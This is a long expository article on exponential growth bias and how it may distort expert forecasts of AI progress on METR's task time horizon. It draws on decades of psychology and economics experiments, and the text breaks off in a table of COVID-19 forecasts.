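# Exponential growth bias when experts judge rates of AI progress

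## How growth is described and how people misjudge it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor, by partly or wholly ignoring compounding (growth on top of earlier growth). Savings at compound interest and epidemics in their first weeks both grow by a constant factor. People readily make this error in laboratory experiments, often by a wide margin. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have multiplied at a fairly steady pace for years, and governments, companies and researchers now ask experts to forecast them. If the experts share the bias, their forecasts will tend to be too low, and the wording of the question may reduce or increase the error.

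### One question in three forms

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which can be used to forecast how long a task the best AI model will be able to complete a few years from now. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR would expect it to succeed four times in five. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how many hours a model can work alone, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

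A forecaster can meet the question in any of these forms:

- **Level:** what will the highest 50% time horizon be on 31 December 2027?
- **Rate:** how many months will the horizon take to double?
- **Date:** when will the horizon reach 167 hours, about a month of human working time?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents results from a panel that forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Forecasting projects choose superforecasters for their accuracy on earlier questions, regardless of their subject knowledge.

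All three forms concern the same curve. If growth is steady and today's level is known, an answer to any one determines the answers to the other two.

### Converting between the forms

A level is the value of a quantity at a stated date, such as a time horizon of 8 hours at the end of 2027. The growth factor is the number that multiplies the level over a stated period. A horizon that goes from 2 hours to 6 hours in a year has a yearly growth factor of 3. The growth rate is the growth factor minus one, here 2, or 200% a year. The two are easy to confuse, because a horizon that grows *by* 200% triples, while one that grows *to* 200% of its old value doubles. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, so a shorter doubling time means faster growth.

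Write T for the doubling time and t for the time that passes, in the same unit. Then:

level after time t = starting level × 2^(t/T)

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate per period)

yearly growth factor = 2^(365/T), with T in days

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the second formula gives T in the same unit of time as the growth rate. Solving the first formula for t gives t = T × log₂(target level / starting level), the time needed to reach the target level. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

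*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. That is 365/207, or 1.76, doublings a year, so the horizon grew by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4, each year, a growth rate of 240%. To convert the annual factor back into a doubling time, ln 2 / ln 3.4 gives 0.566 years, or 207 days.

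The paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. If that horizon doubles every 207 days, it reaches 110 × 2^(730/207) minutes, or roughly 21 hours, two years later. Reaching 167 hours, which is 91 times as long as 110 minutes, takes 6.5 doublings, or about 1,350 days, until around the end of 2028. These projections are no longer good forecasts because later models have run ahead of the trend. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours, whereas the 207-day trend from o3 would have put it near five.

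Two levels and the time between them are enough to calculate a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. The time horizon of o3 is 3,300 times as long, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 193 days. This implied doubling time is close to the 207 days the researchers got by fitting a line through all their models.

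| Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | Yearly growth rate | One hour becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 41% | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% | 4 hours |
| 207 days | 3.4 | 239% | 11.5 hours |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 64 hours |
| 3 months | 16 | 1,500% | 256 hours |

Doubling times can also mislead, because a small difference between two short doubling times leads to very different forecasts, as the last two rows show. Cutting the doubling time from four months to three quadruples the level after two years, whereas cutting it from thirteen months to twelve raises that level by only about a tenth.

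Modest uncertainty about the growth rate likewise becomes large uncertainty about future levels. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, roughly 19% either side. Starting from 110 minutes, two years of growth at those rates leads to 39 hours or 15 hours, a factor of 2.6 apart, and the gap widens further into the future. An expert who gives a very wide range for a future level may therefore be no less sure of the rate than a colleague who gives a neat doubling time.

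The starting level is also uncertain, in some ways more so than the rate. Tasks that take people equally long vary a good deal in how hard they are for AI models, so a test that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon but barely changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon for this reason. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this view. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times, of a size in line with the differences between people, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 207 days, an error of that size in the starting level moves a forecast date by about eight months but doesn't change the forecast rate.

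### Logarithmic scales and S-shaped curves

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart. The gap between 1 and 10 minutes is therefore as tall as the gap between 10 and 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year climbs the same distance every year, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its steepness gives the doubling time. METR's best-known chart uses a logarithmic vertical axis, and Kwa and colleagues estimated the 207-day doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date.

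Many things grow exponentially for a while and then run into a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, a stretched S that starts out almost exactly exponential, bends at about half its ceiling, and flattens. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every period at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five periods it reaches 31, compared with 32 under unlimited doubling. After ten it reaches 506, compared with 1,024, and after thirteen it reaches 891, compared with 8,192.

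The AI data are too noisy to show a difference as small as that between 31 and 32. METR cautioned in a later note on the limits of its method that error bars on time horizons have historically run to a factor of about two in each direction. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to the horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a small change in the early data can move the fitted ceiling almost anywhere. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but a much weaker reason to think there is none, since the early part of the curve would look the same either way. An expert who expects the growth to flatten needs other evidence, such as the supply of chips, money or electricity.

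### Three reasons for a low forecast

Suppose that the best model can complete one-hour tasks one year, two-hour tasks the next and four-hour tasks the year after. A forecaster who adds two hours a year, because that was the latest increase, will predict 6, 8 and 10 hours for the next three years. If the doubling continues, the figures will be 8, 16 and 32. Linearizing means adding a constant amount each period when the quantity in fact multiplies by a constant factor. The bias can also be partial. A forecaster who predicts 7, 12 and 20 hours expects the yearly increases to grow, but by too little.

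The same mistake also distorts forecasts of dates. If the horizon has grown from 1 to 2 to 4 hours in successive years, someone who adds two hours a year will predict that it reaches 32 hours in fourteen years, but continued doubling would take only three. The same person can estimate the growth rate without any compounding, by noticing that each figure is twice the one before. This is the main argument for asking experts about rates and leaving the multiplication to a calculator.

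However, a forecast can be too low without any such mistake. In the earlier example, a horizon of 110 minutes grows to 21 hours in two years on the 207-day trend. Three experts might all forecast about 4.4 hours instead.

- Ana accepts the 207 days. On that trend the horizon rose by some 78 minutes over the past year, so she adds 78 minutes for each of the next two. Her compounding is faulty.
- Ben compounds correctly but thinks that the horizon doubles about every 19 months. He has assumed too slow a rate, perhaps from old figures or from a general impression of the field.
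- Chloe accepts the 207 days and compounds correctly. She expects the trend to hold for under nine months and then stop, because she thinks that developers will run out of something they need.

Only Ana shows exponential growth bias. Ben is wrong about a fact, and seeing the measured trend might correct him. Chloe may not be wrong, depending on what happens to the horizon. Forecasting researchers use the term "trend damping" when people predict that a trend will continue more weakly than it has so far, whether by mistake or for a reason. The term would cover both Ana and Chloe.

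All three gave the same level, so their forecasts can't be told apart by level alone, but they can be by rate. Ana would say 207 days, Ben 19 months, and Chloe 207 days for now with a halt to follow. Real experts will often combine a rate that is somewhat too slow, a vague expectation of limits and some careless multiplication, all of which lower their forecasts. A study that finds experts' forecast levels too low therefore hasn't shown the bias unless it also establishes what rate those experts had in mind and whether they expected it to last.

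### Quantities that can keep doubling

The formulas need a quantity with a true zero and no built-in maximum. Two that forecasters often use are the time horizon and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" more broadly, for the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems.) The totals for leading models have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 operations is tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings, but it can look small because the exponent rises by only one.

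Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot keep doubling. A score of 40% can double only once, to 80%. Gains have to shrink near the top however fast the models improve, and Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a slowdown in scores close to 100% does not prove that AI progress has slowed. An expert who forecasts a rise from 80% to 90% next year, after a rise from 40% to 80% this year, may be accounting for the 100% limit rather than showing exponential growth bias.

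Converting percentages to odds removes the 100% ceiling. A model that goes from 33% to 50% has doubled its odds of a correct answer from 1:2 to 1:1, and one that goes from 99% to 99.5% has also roughly doubled its odds. Lewis objects that this only moves the difficulty, since twice the odds on a set of test questions need not mean twice the ability the test is meant to measure.

He makes a similar complaint about the time horizon, which he regards as a test score put through an exponential transformation. He argues that if ability really rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offer some statistical support for this concern. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between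 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The conversions still hold. A forecaster asked for METR's figure at the end of 2027 is forecasting a number of hours, which can double like any other quantity. But Nguyen and Fithian's result undermines the assumption that a constant doubling time is the natural default over every stretch of the scale, and an expert could reasonably cite it as grounds to expect a change of pace.

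METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding longer tasks raises that limit but can also change existing estimates, as happened when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set. Anyone who poses a question about a future time horizon should therefore specify which set of tasks will settle it.

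## Laboratory experiments on extrapolating exponential growth

Researchers usually trace the study of exponential growth bias to a 1975 experiment by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria. They showed people an index of air pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. At that rate the index would pass 20,000, but most people's predictions were far lower.

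*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers. In this model, people continue the series with a constant multiplier, as exponential growth requires, but the multiplier is much too small because they take in only a fraction of the exponent. For most people that fraction was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. Someone with a fraction of 0.20 who sees a quantity multiply by 2.7 a year would extend it at 2.7^0.2, or about 1.22, a year. Over five years, that takes 148 to about 400. With a graph, the yearly multiplier is only 1.04 and the answer is about 180.

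An answer of 400 is lower even than the 613 given by a straight line that continues the last yearly increase of 93. A line that continues the average increase over the whole series, 36 a year, gives 329. So "people think linearly" doesn't imply a single prediction when people work from a list of numbers. Wagenaar's own explanation is that they compound at too low a rate rather than adding a constant amount.

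### Problems with the 1975 study

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and points out that researchers cite it more and more. Two of his objections concern the pollution question. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave the correct answer as 25,000, but the exponential function behind the series reaches 22,026. They also relied on an unstated assumption about how air pollution develops.

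The wrong answer, 25,000, is 13.5% higher than the correct 22,026. This changes little, because an answer of 400 is less than 2% of either figure. The error matters mainly when counting how many people answered below some share of the correct value. For example, 12,000 is less than half of 25,000 but more than half of 22,026. Even 22,026 is more exact than the question allows, because the five figures it gives are rounded. Extrapolating the growth from 3 to 148 gives about 19,300.

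The unstated assumption is a more serious problem, because five numbers don't determine how growth will continue. A participant might have expected governments to clamp down on pollution, and then a low answer reflects a belief about the world, like Chloe's belief that AI developers will run out of something they need. Even a participant who expected no interference could have chosen a different curve. Wagenaar and Timmers worked out one alternative in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). The simplest polynomial (a sum of powers of time) that passes through all five figures reaches 2,625 four years after the last of them, while the exponential reaches about 8,100. The exponential is neater, but the five figures don't rule out the polynomial.

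Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, describe the evidence for the bias as wide and robust. Whether that holds without the 1975 study depends on how well later experimenters ruled out the other explanations. The experiments that stated the growth rate outright are much stronger evidence here than those that only told people to assume that nothing would interfere.

### More figures, and falling ones

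Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people extrapolate better when they have more data. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden short series of numbers and asked what value each series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Some students saw a given stretch of growth, such as the rise from 3 to 148, as three numbers, while others saw it as five or seven. Students had 20 seconds per problem. The steepest series rose from 5 to 2,981.

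Students underestimated growth more when they saw more figures. When the figures covered five years, students who saw three gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. For the slowest series, where the correct answer was about 8,100, the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted correspond to answers of roughly 780 with three figures, 440 with five and 320 with seven.

Their explanation is that people look at the gaps between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when more figures are shown. A jump from 20 straight to 148 looks more dramatic than the sequence 20, 39, 76, 148. The fraction of the exponent that students took in was close to zero in every group (–0.09, 0.07 and 0.03 for three, five and seven figures). Only a second parameter in the model, which Wagenaar and Timmers describe as the willingness to produce large numbers, differed much between groups. Seeing fewer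 figures gave students a vague sense that the answer would be big, but didn't make them more sensitive to the rate of growth.

The result also counts against a rival theory from the psychologist Jones, who proposed in 1977 that people fit polynomials to what they see. That theory predicts the opposite effect, because the simplest polynomial through seven points climbs faster than the simplest one through three. For the slowest series, it predicts 737, 2,625 and 4,035. The first is close to the students' answers, but the others are far too high.

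Wagenaar and Timmers (1979) had seen the same effect of extra data in their experiments on duckweed spreading over a pond. Those experiments presented growth without numbers, so the underestimation doesn't seem to come only from a reluctance to write down a large number.

A forecaster who glances down a long list of AI model releases may therefore arrive at a lower estimate than one who sees only the first, middle and last releases. But the students had only 20 seconds, and an expert who fits a line to the list is doing a different task.

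People's estimates were considerably more accurate when a growing series was replaced with its falling counterpart. Timmers and Wagenaar noted that many growing quantities have such a counterpart. For example, as a population grows, the land per person shrinks. They printed the pollution-style series next to one that falls through 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and remarked that many readers will find it easier to believe that the second ends at 3 than that the first ends at 22,026. In their experiment, 35 students at Utrecht saw 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Some estimated the level in 1980, and others estimated the year in which the series would reach a given level.

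Among the students asked to estimate levels, the best quarter answered correctly. The median student accounted for between 54% and 65% of the exponent, compared with the usual 20% for rising numbers. Students asked to estimate a year did even better. The correct year was always 1980, and at least three quarters of their answers were no later than about 1982.

Even so, the remaining error fits poorly with the idea that people extrapolate in straight lines. The steepest series that started near 1,000 falls by half each year and reaches 61 in the fifth, so it should be just under 2 five years later. A straight line through the last two figures falls too fast, reaching zero within a year. The parameters for the median student give about 6 after five years, which is too high because these students were compounding the decline at too weak a rate.

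Graphs gave a similar but smaller improvement. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 charts, each with a rising curve and a falling curve that would reach the edge at the same moment. In 67% of the comparisons, the students thought the falling curve would get there first.

Timmers and Wagenaar also argued that the correct answer on a rising series lies so far above the numbers shown that nearly everyone fails, and that such a task can't measure individual bias any more than asking people to lift a 1,000-kilogram weight can measure their strength. On this reading, the original figure of 0.20 reflects the difficulty of the task and shouldn't be treated as a personal trait of an expert. The difficulty applies fairly well to AI progress, since the pollution index grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for AI task lengths is equivalent to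 a factor of 3.4 a year.

### When people know the growth rate

Wagenaar and Timmers divide extrapolation into two stages, finding the rule behind the figures and then applying it. They attribute most of the error to the first stage, because people who continued a series year by year used the same undersized multiplier at every step and were no more sensitive to the series' growth than people who went straight to the final year. But failing to find the rule can't explain all of the bias, which persists even when people are told the growth rate.

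In 1983 Keren gave Canadians and Israelis a rate of inflation and asked them to estimate future prices. Both groups guessed too low. The Israelis, who had recently lived through far higher inflation, were off by much less, and a second experiment after Israel changed its currency confirmed the difference. Experience of fast growth seems to have helped, but perhaps only by making the Israelis, who were used to prices with many zeros, more willing to name large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar reported that this was the main effect of experience in the 1975 study, rather than greater sensitivity to the growth rate.

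Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected to Keren's analysis and argued that a polynomial fits the answers better than an exponential with a reduced exponent. Neither Jones nor Keren disputed that people's price estimates were too low.

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff asked 569 members of a US household panel, recruited to represent the national population, ten questions about pairs of assets. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% each period, and participants had to say what fixed sum would be worth as much after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and answers $300.

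Levy and Tasoff paid participants $5 for finishing, plus up to 80 cents per question for accuracy, and gave them a week to answer. They neither forbade nor suggested using calculators, spreadsheets or advice from friends, which was sensible because people make financial decisions under the same conditions.

They then estimated an accuracy score, α, for each person, where 0 means extrapolating in a straight line and 1 means compounding correctly. The median was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.65). A third of the sample scored almost exactly 0, and only 4% scored within a hundredth of 1. Education, age and sex made no difference to the score.

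Poor arithmetic in general doesn't explain the result. In one question, participants had to give the value of $100 after a single period at 4%, which involves no compounding. About three quarters got it right, and those who got it wrong had about the same α as the rest. After Levy and Tasoff showed 185 people a chart of how $100 grows at the relevant rates, those people answered later questions no better than the control group.

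Using a calculator was, however, associated with accuracy. The 6% of people who reported using one online had a median α of 0.96. Careful people may be more likely to use calculators, so the tool may not explain all of their accuracy, but a spreadsheet does the compounding for anyone who enters a growth rate. An AI expert who builds a small model before answering is therefore much less exposed to the bias than one who answers a survey quickly by intuition, and a study of expert forecasts should record which method respondents used.

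These experiments largely answer Hamann's second objection. An interest rate that applies "each period" has a conventional meaning that a pollution index lacks, and participants give the straight-line answer too often and too exactly for it to be a forecast that growth will slow. The bias in stated-rate problems would be well established without Wagenaar and Sagaria's study, but the claim that people miss nearly all of the growth in a series of numbers would have weaker support. The Leiden results support that claim too, but they come from the same research group and a similar task.

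The bias is also associated with lower savings and wealth. Levy and Tasoff matched 296 participants to financial records and found that, other things equal, a fully accurate person had accumulated 55% to 90% more assets than a fully biased one. They caution that this doesn't establish causation. In 2009, the economists Stango and Zinman had already found lower savings and net worth among Americans who made larger errors on an interest-rate question in national surveys from 1977 and 1983. Levy and Tasoff consider that question a rough proxy for the bias, since respondents weren't paid for accuracy and the answer depends partly on their beliefs about typical interest rates.

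### Recalling and predicting coronavirus cases

All these tasks are artificial, but Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested people on growth that was in the news. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, they asked Americans online in late March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days.

The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. People overestimated the figures for the first three days and underestimated those for the last two, and they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated growth more than liberals did and gave higher figures for the early days.

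The errors in both directions are useful evidence, because a simple dislike of large numbers would have lowered the estimates for every day. But Lammers and colleagues don't rule out a more mundane explanation. People who remember the rough scale of the outbreak but not the daily counts will guess somewhere in the middle for every day, which flattens any curve, exponential or not. The study also tested recall rather than extrapolation. It shows that people misjudged recent growth, which makes them resemble Ben, who assumes too slow a rate, as much as Ana, who compounds badly.

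A second experiment has the same ambiguity. Lammers and colleagues warned half of their participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and told them that cases in the United States were doubling every three days. The warned group recalled a more sharply curved rise. They had read about compounding and the correct doubling time in the same paragraph, so either could explain the difference.

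Their third experiment separates the two much better. Everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. One group then directly estimated the number 15 days ahead. The other first estimated the number at 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Since 15 days is five doublings, steady growth would multiply the cases by 32. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, or 2.7 times as high, although both groups had the same information about the rate.

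The two-stage account reconciles this with the finding from the 1970s that going step by step doesn't help. When people have to guess the multiplier from a series, they carry the same wrong multiplier through every step, so adding steps doesn't help. If they know the doubling time and their steps match it, they only have to double the previous value. For AI forecasts, this suggests that intermediate dates are worth adding to a question when the expert already has a rate in mind, but may not help an expert who is still estimating the rate from a chart.

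### Three formulas for the error

Researchers have turned these results into formulas that predict what a biased person will answer. In each of them r is the true growth rate per period and t the number of periods. Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, in the form in which Levy and Tasoff quote it, is:

perceived level = a × starting level × (1 + r)^(bt)

Here b is the fraction of the exponent that people perceive, and a is their willingness to name large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar put a inside the power, so it multiplies the level at every step rather than once, as in the other version. The two versions agree when a is 1. When a is 1.22, the estimate for five figures in the Leiden experiment, it multiplies the answer after four steps by 2.2 in their version and by 1.2 in the other. Estimates of a therefore mean little unless the paper states which version it uses.

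Stango and Zinman drop a and write b as 1 – θ, where θ measures the bias:

perceived level = starting level × (1 + r)^((1 – θ)t)

They define the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that a later review protocol, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, quotes. But no value of θ makes the formula linear. At θ = 1 the person expects no growth, and at values between 0 and 1 the person expects exponential growth with a longer doubling time. A θ of 0.5 doubles the doubling time, so the person expects the same levels as someone who, like Ben, assumes too slow a rate.

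Levy and Tasoff's formula does contain the straight line. For a rate that can change from period to period, the perceived growth factor is:

∏(1 + αr) + Σ(1 – α)r

where ∏ multiplies the terms for all periods together and Σ adds them up. At a constant rate it becomes:

perceived growth factor = (1 + αr)^t + (1 – α)rt

In the formula, a share α of the interest earns further interest and the rest earns none. When α is 1, the second term vanishes and the answer is correct. When α is 0, the formula reduces to 1 + rt, a straight line. The formula is not a weighted average of the line and the true curve. For the asset that grows at 10% per period for 20 periods, α = 0.5 gives $365, whereas the average of the linear answer ($300) and the correct one ($673) is $486.

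Levy and Tasoff list several reasons to prefer their version. A model with b below 1 predicts an error after a single period, but most of their participants made none. It also can't reproduce simple interest, which fits a third of the sample. For assets that lose value, a straight line gives estimates that are too low, while a shrunken exponent gives estimates that are too high. On questions with negative interest, twice as many participants guessed too low as too high.

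The Utrecht students erred the other way on steeply falling series. They had to infer the rate from figures, whereas Levy and Tasoff told participants the rate, which may be why no single formula fits both sets of results. A formula with a shrunken exponent suits people who form an impression from data, while the mattress formula suits those who have a rate but don't know how to apply it. Both kinds of error could occur in the same forecast.

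### What the formulas predict for fast growth

Much of the evidence on stated growth rates involves modest growth, where the bias is easy to overlook. With 5% growth per period over 20 periods, even a person who ignores compounding altogether underestimates the final value by only 25%. Quantities in AI can grow much faster.

Suppose the length of task that an AI model can complete doubles every four months. Two years contain six such periods, so the length grows 64-fold. Someone who linearizes adds 100% of the starting value six times and expects 7-fold growth. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, the expected growth is 2^3, or 8-fold. With b at 0.2, the value from the number series, it is only 2.3-fold. With α at 0.5, close to the American median, it is 1.5^6 + 3, or about 14-fold. Even with α at 0.9, it is 48-fold, a quarter too low.

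If the task length starts at one hour, these people forecast 7, 8 and 14 hours, while the trend leads to 64. A researcher who calculated doubling times from the forecasts alone would get 8.5, 8 and 6.2 months.

A second forecast date would help to tell them apart. The straight-line forecaster expects 4-fold growth after one year and 13-fold after four, so the implied doubling time lengthens from 6 months to 13. With b at 0.5, it stays at 8 months. However, an expert with good reasons to expect a slowdown would also forecast a lengthening doubling time.

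The predictions also depend on the time period used to state the rate. Doubling every four months is the same as growing 8-fold, or by 700%, each year. Given the yearly rate, the straight-line forecaster adds 700% twice and expects 15-fold growth, more than twice the earlier answer.

| How the question states the growth | Periods in two years | Straight line (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
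| 19% a month | 24 | 5.5-fold | 11-fold | 8-fold |
| Doubles every four months | 6 | 7-fold | 14-fold | 8-fold |
| 8 times a year | 2 | 15-fold | 27-fold | 8-fold |
| 64 times in two years | 1 | 64-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |

Levy and Tasoff deliberately built this dependence into their model. Shorter periods leave more compounding for people to neglect, and Levy and Tasoff argue that this is why a British payday lender advertised "1 percent per day", a rate that compounds to 3,778% a year. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula gives 8-fold in every row because its result doesn't depend on the period used to express the same growth. An experiment that varied only the period could therefore help decide between the models.

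The formulas assume a known period, which an interest rate specifies. An expert looking at a chart of AI progress isn't given one and might think in months, years or model generations. The size of the predicted error then depends on which period the expert uses, and the researcher can't see that.

Asking for rates also doesn't avoid the problem. Levy and Tasoff show that a biased person who works backwards from a debt and its repayments to the interest rate will overestimate the rate per period. The same would happen with two AI measurements. Suppose someone knows only that a task length went from 1 hour to 64 hours in two years. If they spread the increase evenly over six four-month periods, they get a growth rate of 1,050% per period, when the true rate is 100%. If they then extend the line for another two years, the same mistake makes their forecast far too low, at 127 hours instead of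 the 4,096 that continued doubling gives.

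## Experts in other fields facing exponential growth

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Compared with them, an AI researcher is probably better at compounding a growth rate, which should protect against Ana's mistake, and probably has a better idea of what the rate is, which should protect against Ben's. Real forecasts require both, but questions that state the growth rate test only skill at compounding.

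### People trained in economics and finance

*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) describes four experiments on how well people judge growth over many years. In one question, which Mother Jones (2009) described, an economy grows by 5% a year for 25 years and ends up 238.64% larger. According to a passage from the paper that Econlib (2009) quoted, between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the correct figure.

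Ignoring compounding can't account for most of these answers. Someone who adds 5% twenty-five times gets 125%, which is slightly more than half the correct figure. That answer would have been among the closest 10–15%, and at least seven in ten participants must have guessed lower. Christandl and Fetchenhauer attribute the underestimates to a mix of unsuitable calculation methods, which is consistent with these results.

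The experts underestimated growth by less than the laypeople did, but both groups' estimates were clearly too low whenever the rate was above 1%. At 1%, compounding hardly matters, since it raises total growth over 25 years only from 25% to 28%. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, and describing the growth as a financial investment helped only slightly. The question supplied the rate, so knowing about the economy was of little use, and the experts' remaining error came from failing to work out what the rate implied.

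Growth is easier to estimate from doubling times. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating Economic Growth* (2009) recommends dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which gives a doubling time of 14 years here. The economy would quadruple in 28 years, so in 25 it should slightly more than triple, which is growth of just over 200%. The writer at Mother Jones had guessed a doubling time of 12 years and reached 300%. Two bloggers are weak evidence, but both came much closer than most participants, even though one started from the wrong doubling time.

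Business students who have studied compound interest also make large errors when they answer by intuition. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested 76 second-year students at a German university that teaches the subject extensively in the first year. The median student scored full marks on tests of numeracy and financial literacy. When the students had no calculator, their median answer was 54% too low on questions about future values and 41% too high on questions that required working backwards to a present value.

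The students answered the same 14 household finance questions twice, first with pen and paper and then with a pocket calculator. Cordes and colleagues call an error arithmetic if the calculator removed it and conceptual if it remained. They reason that a student who still made the error either didn't know what to calculate or found the task too complicated.

| What the question combined | Answers within 10%, no calculator | Answers within 10%, with calculator | Average confidence of being within 10%, with calculator |
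|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growth processes, added or subtracted | 5% | 87% | 83% |
| Two growth processes, multiplied | 8% | 78% | 80% |
| Several sums growing for different lengths of time | 2% | 10% | 59% |

Some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time, but practice alone is unlikely to take anyone from 11% to 89%. So nearly all of the error on the first three kinds of question was arithmetic. Many AI forecasts are structured like the first or third kind. Projecting a time horizon requires one growth rate, and projecting training compute may require multiplying growth in spending by growth in computing per dollar.

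The students overestimated their intuition. Without the calculator, they put the chance that an answer was within 10% of the correct value at 37% on average, but only 8% of answers were. They also misjudged where the calculator would help. When Cordes and colleagues asked what they would pay to use it on each question, with up to €15 at stake, they offered about €8.50 whether the question was easy or hard. The calculator raised their earnings by €8.23 on the simplest questions but by only €1.62 on the hardest. A student's uncertainty predicted the offer much better than the calculator's actual benefit did.

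Knowing the formula seems to improve intuition as well as calculation. *In Equations We Trust* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) found that people who could calculate compound savings gave less biased estimates of both savings and debts, even without a calculator. But some of them applied a version of the savings formula to debts, where it doesn't apply, and got answers far above the original loan. An AI forecaster could make a similar mistake by applying a doubling-time formula to a benchmark percentage.

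In an experiment reported in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016), a spreadsheet was much less useful than the calculator. The experiment asked students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions about growing assets and paid them up to $25. On a scale where 0 means treating growth as a straight line and 1 means compounding correctly, the median student scored 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the American public. Students who worked unaided earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answers would have been worth another $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70. Of these students, 86% were overconfident, and the most biased tended to be the most overconfident.

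Students who received a spreadsheet earned $11.47, 14 cents more than those who worked unaided. The groups had 36 and 48 students, so the estimate is imprecise. A gain of about $2 is plausible, but gains as large as the German students' are unlikely. On nearly half the questions, students valued the spreadsheet as highly as the correct answer.

These results are compatible if a tool helps only people who know what to enter. The German students had just spent a year learning the formulas, and their calculators helped them little on questions that went beyond what they knew. The American students had more varied backgrounds, and many of their questions involved regular contributions or changing interest rates. In Levy and Tasoff's other study, the few members of the public who did well with an online calculator presumably knew how to use it.

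Most AI experts probably resemble the German students on the simple questions, and may not notice how much less accurate their intuition is than their calculations. An expert's confidence in a quick answer is therefore poor evidence that they accounted for compounding correctly.

### Epidemic forecasts

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020, nearly all of them between the 7th and the 12th. They recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, and the laypeople also took a numeracy test.

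| Question | Outcome | Median expert | Median layperson in the top quarter for numeracy | Median layperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections in 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

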